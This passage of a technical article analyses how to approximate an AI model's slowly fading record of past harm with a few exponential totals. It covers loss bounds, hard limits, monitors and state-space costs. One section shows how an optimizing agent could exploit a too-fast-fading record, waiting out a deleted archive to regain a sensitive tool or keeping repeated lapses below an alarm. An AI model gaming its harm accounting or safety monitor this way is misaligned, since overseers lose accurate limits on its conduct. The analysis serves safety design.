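The middle step holds because π̂ is optimal under the fit. An agent that plans with the fit therefore loses at most 2Lε/(1−γ) compared with one that remembers everything. A policy that meets a safety budget under the fit can exceed the true budget by at most half that amount, Lε/(1−γ), so the designer can tighten the budget by that much in advance.

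The bound assumes the full error ε from the first step, although the error takes time to build up. Counting the error at each step as it grows gives a smaller bound on the loss,

2L x_max Σ γ^u |k(u) − k̂(u)| / (1−γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the gaps of the four-exponential fit add up to 0.33 instead of 0.77. Unlike the plain sum, the discounted sum stays finite even if the assistant runs forever.

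Even the smaller bound can be nearly useless. For the assistant whose charge is H², H can reach 7.49 over a run of 1,000 steps, so L is about 15 and the two bounds on the loss are about 2,300 and 980. An assistant that lapsed at every step would have a discounted charge of about 2,300, so the first bound rules out almost nothing.

The agent's decisions change much less. If the assistant has a clean history and will never lapse again, the harm from one interruption is 1.60 under the true curve and 1.51 under the fit. Only a message worth between 1.51 and 1.60 leads to a different choice.

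### When remembered harm changes the environment

The argument fails if H also affects what happens next, for example because an annoyed user is more likely to mute the assistant. The fit then misprices the harm and also mispredicts the user. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, cover both errors. An approximate information state is a summary of the past that predicts the current reward to within one tolerance and its own next value to within another, δ. With Lε as the error in the charge, their bound on the loss is

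2(Lε + γρδ)/(1−γ),

where ρ measures how strongly the agent's future prospects depend on the summary. If H doesn't affect the environment, δ is zero and the earlier bound returns. The totals themselves add nothing to δ, because the agent updates them exactly. All of δ comes from predicting the environment with Ĥ instead of H.

Suppose that each unit of H raises the chance of muting by one percentage point per step, and that the best and worst situations the assistant can face differ by 400 units of future cost. With 12 exponentials that stay within 1% of the curve for 1,000 steps, the error in H is at most 0.075. If L = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound without muting is 15. With muting, the predicted chance of muting can be off by up to 0.00075, which adds an error of up to 0.3 units of future cost at every step and raises the bound to 74. The designer can get the same result from the bound without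 muting by replacing the slope L with L + 0.99 × 0.01 × 400, or about 5.

The feedback term also grows faster with the planning horizon than the pricing term does. The range of future costs is itself roughly proportional to 1/(1−γ), so the feedback term grows as 1/(1−γ)². Moving γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the pricing term by about 10 and the feedback term by about 100. Subramanian and colleagues point out that their bound is still tighter by a factor of 1/(1−γ) than one Abel and colleagues published in 2016.

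They assume that rewards stay within a finite range. Under 1/(1+u), rewards can leave any finite range if the assistant never stops lapsing and its charge keeps rising with H, so the designer needs to fix the run length or cap the charge.

Later work also splits the loss into reward error and prediction error. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains a summarizer to feed a separate acting agent, notes that the prediction error vanishes if the environment is static. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) tightens the bound from Subramanian and Mahajan's 2019 paper, and *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar bound for an agent that prepares for the worst outcome instead of the average one. If the true curve is a finite sum of exponentials, both errors can be zero. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement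 Learning* (2026) proves that an agent that updates an ideal summary of this kind step by step loses nothing compared with one that uses the full history.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the errors in both reward and safety cost for an agent that keeps only a recent window of its history. The guarantee depends on the error shrinking like (1−κ)^l as the window length l grows, for some constant κ between 0 and 1. Power-law harm shrinks more slowly than this, so even a long window can miss much of H.

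Such bounds can be very loose in practice. Chen (2026), in *AURA*, a preprint from a robotics company, measured the two errors for a robot memory with a fixed size of 4,224 bytes. The average error in predicting actions was only 0.0021, but the guaranteed bound on the loss was 52.69, even though values could differ by at most 10. Chen calls the bound vacuous and presents it as a demonstration of the method. Better proofs can't always tighten these bounds, though. For agents that maximize long-run average reward, *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) gives an example in which the loss is of the order of the model error times the time it takes to get from one state to another.

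### A limit of five

None of these guarantees cover a hard limit, because the penalty jumps at the limit and no finite L describes the jump. Suppose the designer sets a limit of 5 on remembered harm, and the assistant commits a one-unit lapse at every step, starting at step 1. After n steps, the true H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which first exceeds 5 at step 83. If the designer had modelled the harm as 0.5^u, they would never get an alarm, because that total never exceeds 2. The four-exponential fit crosses the limit at step 122.

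By step 83 the fit is only 0.37 too low, but the alarm comes 39 steps late because H grows by 1/n at step n, so even a small shortfall takes many more lapses to make up. An error of ε multiplies the crossing time by roughly e^ε, which is 1.45 for an error of 0.37. If the limit were 7.6, the true total would cross it at step 1,122, but the fit never would because it cannot exceed 7.52.

A designer who can't accept late alarms can multiply the fit by 1.4. The fit falls short by at most 28% over 1,000 steps, so the scaled fit never understates a harm in that time. But the alarm now comes at step 24, when the true total is 3.78. The assistant can commit only 23 lapses before the alarm, although the limit allows 82.

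Adding a margin works better here. If no step adds more than one unit, the fit can be at most 0.77 too low during the first 1,000 steps, so Ĥ + 0.77 is never below H. With this margin, the alarm comes at step 53. The designer can also let the margin grow with time, so that at each step it equals the largest shortfall possible by then. This requires only a clock, and in this example it puts the alarm at step 83. The growing margin is still too large for a well-behaved assistant, because after 1,000 steps without a lapse it is 0.76 while the true harm is zero.

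| Record of harm | First step above 5 | True H at that step |
|---|---|---|
| True curve, 1/(1+u) | 83 | 5.00 |
| 0.5^u | never | – |
| Four exponentials | 122 | 5.39 |
| Four exponentials, times 1.4 | 24 | 3.78 |
| Four exponentials, plus 0.77 | 53 | 4.56 |
| Four exponentials, plus a growing margin | 83 | 5.00 |
| Twelve exponentials within 1%, scaled up to stay above the truth | 75 to 83 | 4.90 to 5.00 |

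Multiplying by 1.4 protects against harms of any size, but both margins rely on harm being capped at one unit per step. If a single step could do 100 units of harm, the fixed margin would have to be 77, which is useless with a limit of 5. Using more exponentials avoids the problem, because a fit that is always within 1% needs only a small correction, whatever the size of the harms.

The choice depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. If it is meant to prevent a user from getting irritated, an overshoot of 0.39 is probably harmless, and four totals are enough. If exceeding the limit would do serious damage, the designer has to either leave some of the budget unused or track more variables.

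A separate monitor can also calculate H exactly from a log of lapses and block any action that would exceed the limit, while the agent plans with a few totals. The limit then holds exactly, but the agent will sometimes plan an interruption that the monitor blocks. This makes its predictions of the environment worse, and δ measures that error.

### Waiting out the slowest exponential

The four-exponential fit falls too fast beyond its slowest time constant of 1,000 steps, and an optimizer can exploit this. Suppose the assistant deletes a company's archive and causes 10,000 units of harm. At x = 10,000 (where x = 1 + u), the deletion truly counts as 1 unit, but the fit counts it as about 0.001.

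Suppose also that the assistant may use a sensitive tool only while remembered harm is below 0.5. Under the true curve it must wait 20,000 steps after the deletion, but under the fit it waits about 3,750. If the harm is ten times larger, the true wait rises to 200,000 steps, while the wait under the fit rises only to about 6,050, so the agent skips a larger share of the required wait when the harm is larger. The agent can find the strategy of waiting without knowing the true curve, because it plans in a model where waiting clears the remembered harm.

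The same weakness can let small lapses go undetected without any waiting. If an assistant lapses at every second step, Ĥ stays below 4.11 forever and never triggers an alarm under a limit of 5, but the true total passes 5 after about 6,200 steps and keeps rising. Multiplying the fit by 1.4 would stop this pattern, but the archive would still count as only about 0.001 at x = 10,000. The multiplied curve drops below the true curve at about x = 1,500.

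Adding a fifth exponential with a time constant of 10,000 steps, fitted the same way, helps with both problems. The archive now counts as 0.78 at x = 10,000, much closer to the true value of 1, and the assistant that lapses at every second step triggers an alarm, though only at about step 18,600. But the fit still underestimates older harm. At x = 100,000, the deletion should count as 0.1, and the fit gives 0.0001. The slowest time constant therefore has to be long compared with the whole run, including any time the agent could spend waiting.

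A permanent term removes the weakness. If 0.0001 of every harm never fades, the archive can never count as less than 1. The agent has to keep one running total for this, and because that total never shrinks, it causes the same problem as a spent safety budget. An assistant that lapses once every hundred steps would permanently use up a limit of 5 within five million steps, although the true remembered harm would be only about 1.1.

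The designer can combine the permanent term with a curve kept above the true one. Multiplying the four-exponential fit by 1.4 and adding a permanent 0.0002 gives a curve that does not understate a harm at any age. This takes five variables and has the drawbacks of both methods, which are early alarms and a slow build-up of harm that never heals.

If the run has a known end, a longer slowest time constant is the better remedy because it follows the true curve more closely. A permanent term makes more sense if the run has no fixed end and harms are rare but possibly enormous, because being locked out in the distant future is then a smaller risk than forgetting a catastrophe.

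### What each extra total costs

If a planner's table has 20 levels for each total, four totals multiply the number of states by 20⁴, or 160,000. A problem with 1,000 states then grows to 160 million, which is large but still feasible. Twelve totals would multiply the number of states by about 4 × 10¹⁵, which is not feasible.

Twenty levels may also be too few. The slowest of the four totals can reach 1,000, so its levels are about 53 units apart, but one step changes it by at most one unit. If the planner rounds to the nearest level after every step, a total of zero stays at zero after a lapse, and a total at a higher level never fades. The planner can avoid this by keeping the totals exact and interpolating between the table's entries.

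Yu and colleagues' algorithm tracks accumulated constraint violation in a variable that it rounds at every step, which requires a very fine grid. Over T steps, the variable has up to 4T^1.5 + 1 levels, or about 23 million in their experiment of 32,000 steps. A fading total can use a coarser grid because its rounding errors fade too, but totals that fade slowly still need finer grids than those that fade quickly.

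Some extra variables enlarge the table by only a small factor. For example, Cordiano and colleagues show how to write a limit on the probability that H ever exceeds 5 as an additive constraint. They add a second bit to the one that drops to 0 at the first breach. The second bit is 1 only at the step of that breach, so its expected sum over the run is the probability of a breach. The two bits together take only three combinations, so they triple the size of the table.

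Learning from experience is affected less than planning is. Yu and colleagues note that their added variable follows a known rule, so their agent only has to learn how the original environment behaves and can pool observations from all levels of the variable. The same is true of fading totals, as long as H doesn't affect the environment. If annoyed users behave differently, the agent has to learn how they behave at different levels of H, so it needs more data.

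Function approximation further reduces the storage needed, because a neural network that estimates future costs takes the 12 totals as 12 more inputs instead of storing a value for every combination. But the bounds above assume that the agent finds the best policy under the fit, and an agent that relies on a network trained on a limited sample of histories may not. The network's estimates are especially likely to be wrong after rare histories, such as one enormous harm followed by a long wait.

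### Choosing the number of exponentials

The following procedure brings these considerations together. The figures are for harm that fades as 1/(1+u), with at most one unit per step.

1. Check whether the charge needs a record at all. If it is proportional to H and nothing else depends on H, charge for each harm up front and use no extra variables.

2. Set the horizon. For a discounted charge, a few multiples of 1/(1−γ) are usually enough. For a hard limit, or a permission that returns when H is low, the horizon is the whole run, because the agent can wait.

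3. Translate the acceptable loss into an error in H. For a smooth charge, divide the loss by 2L/(1−γ), after raising L if H affects the environment. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an acceptable loss of 10 units, the allowed error is 0.05. For a hard limit, decide how early an alarm may come and whether it may ever be late.

4. Translate that into an error in the curve. Dividing 0.05 by the discounted sum of the curve, 4.65, gives a relative error of about 1.1%. For the limit of 5, a curve that overstates harm by at most 2% gives an alarm no more than eight steps early.

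5. Read off the number of exponentials. At 1% accuracy it takes 12 for a thousand steps and 17 for a million. If alarms must never be late, divide the fitted curve by 0.99 so that it stays above the truth. If the run may outlast the horizon, add a permanent term or plan to add a slower exponential later.

6. Try fewer. The bounds are pessimistic, so train the agent with four or five totals and score its behaviour with the exact H from a log. The test should include steady lapses, bursts, and a large harm followed by a long wait. It should also include the histories that the trained agent itself produces, because an optimizer may find a weakness that the designer didn't think to test. If the true cost hardly changes when the agent gets another total, the smaller number is enough.

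If even the smallest adequate number is too large for a table, the designer can use function approximation. Alternatively, the designer can have a monitor with the full log enforce the limit, but the agent will then plan less well.
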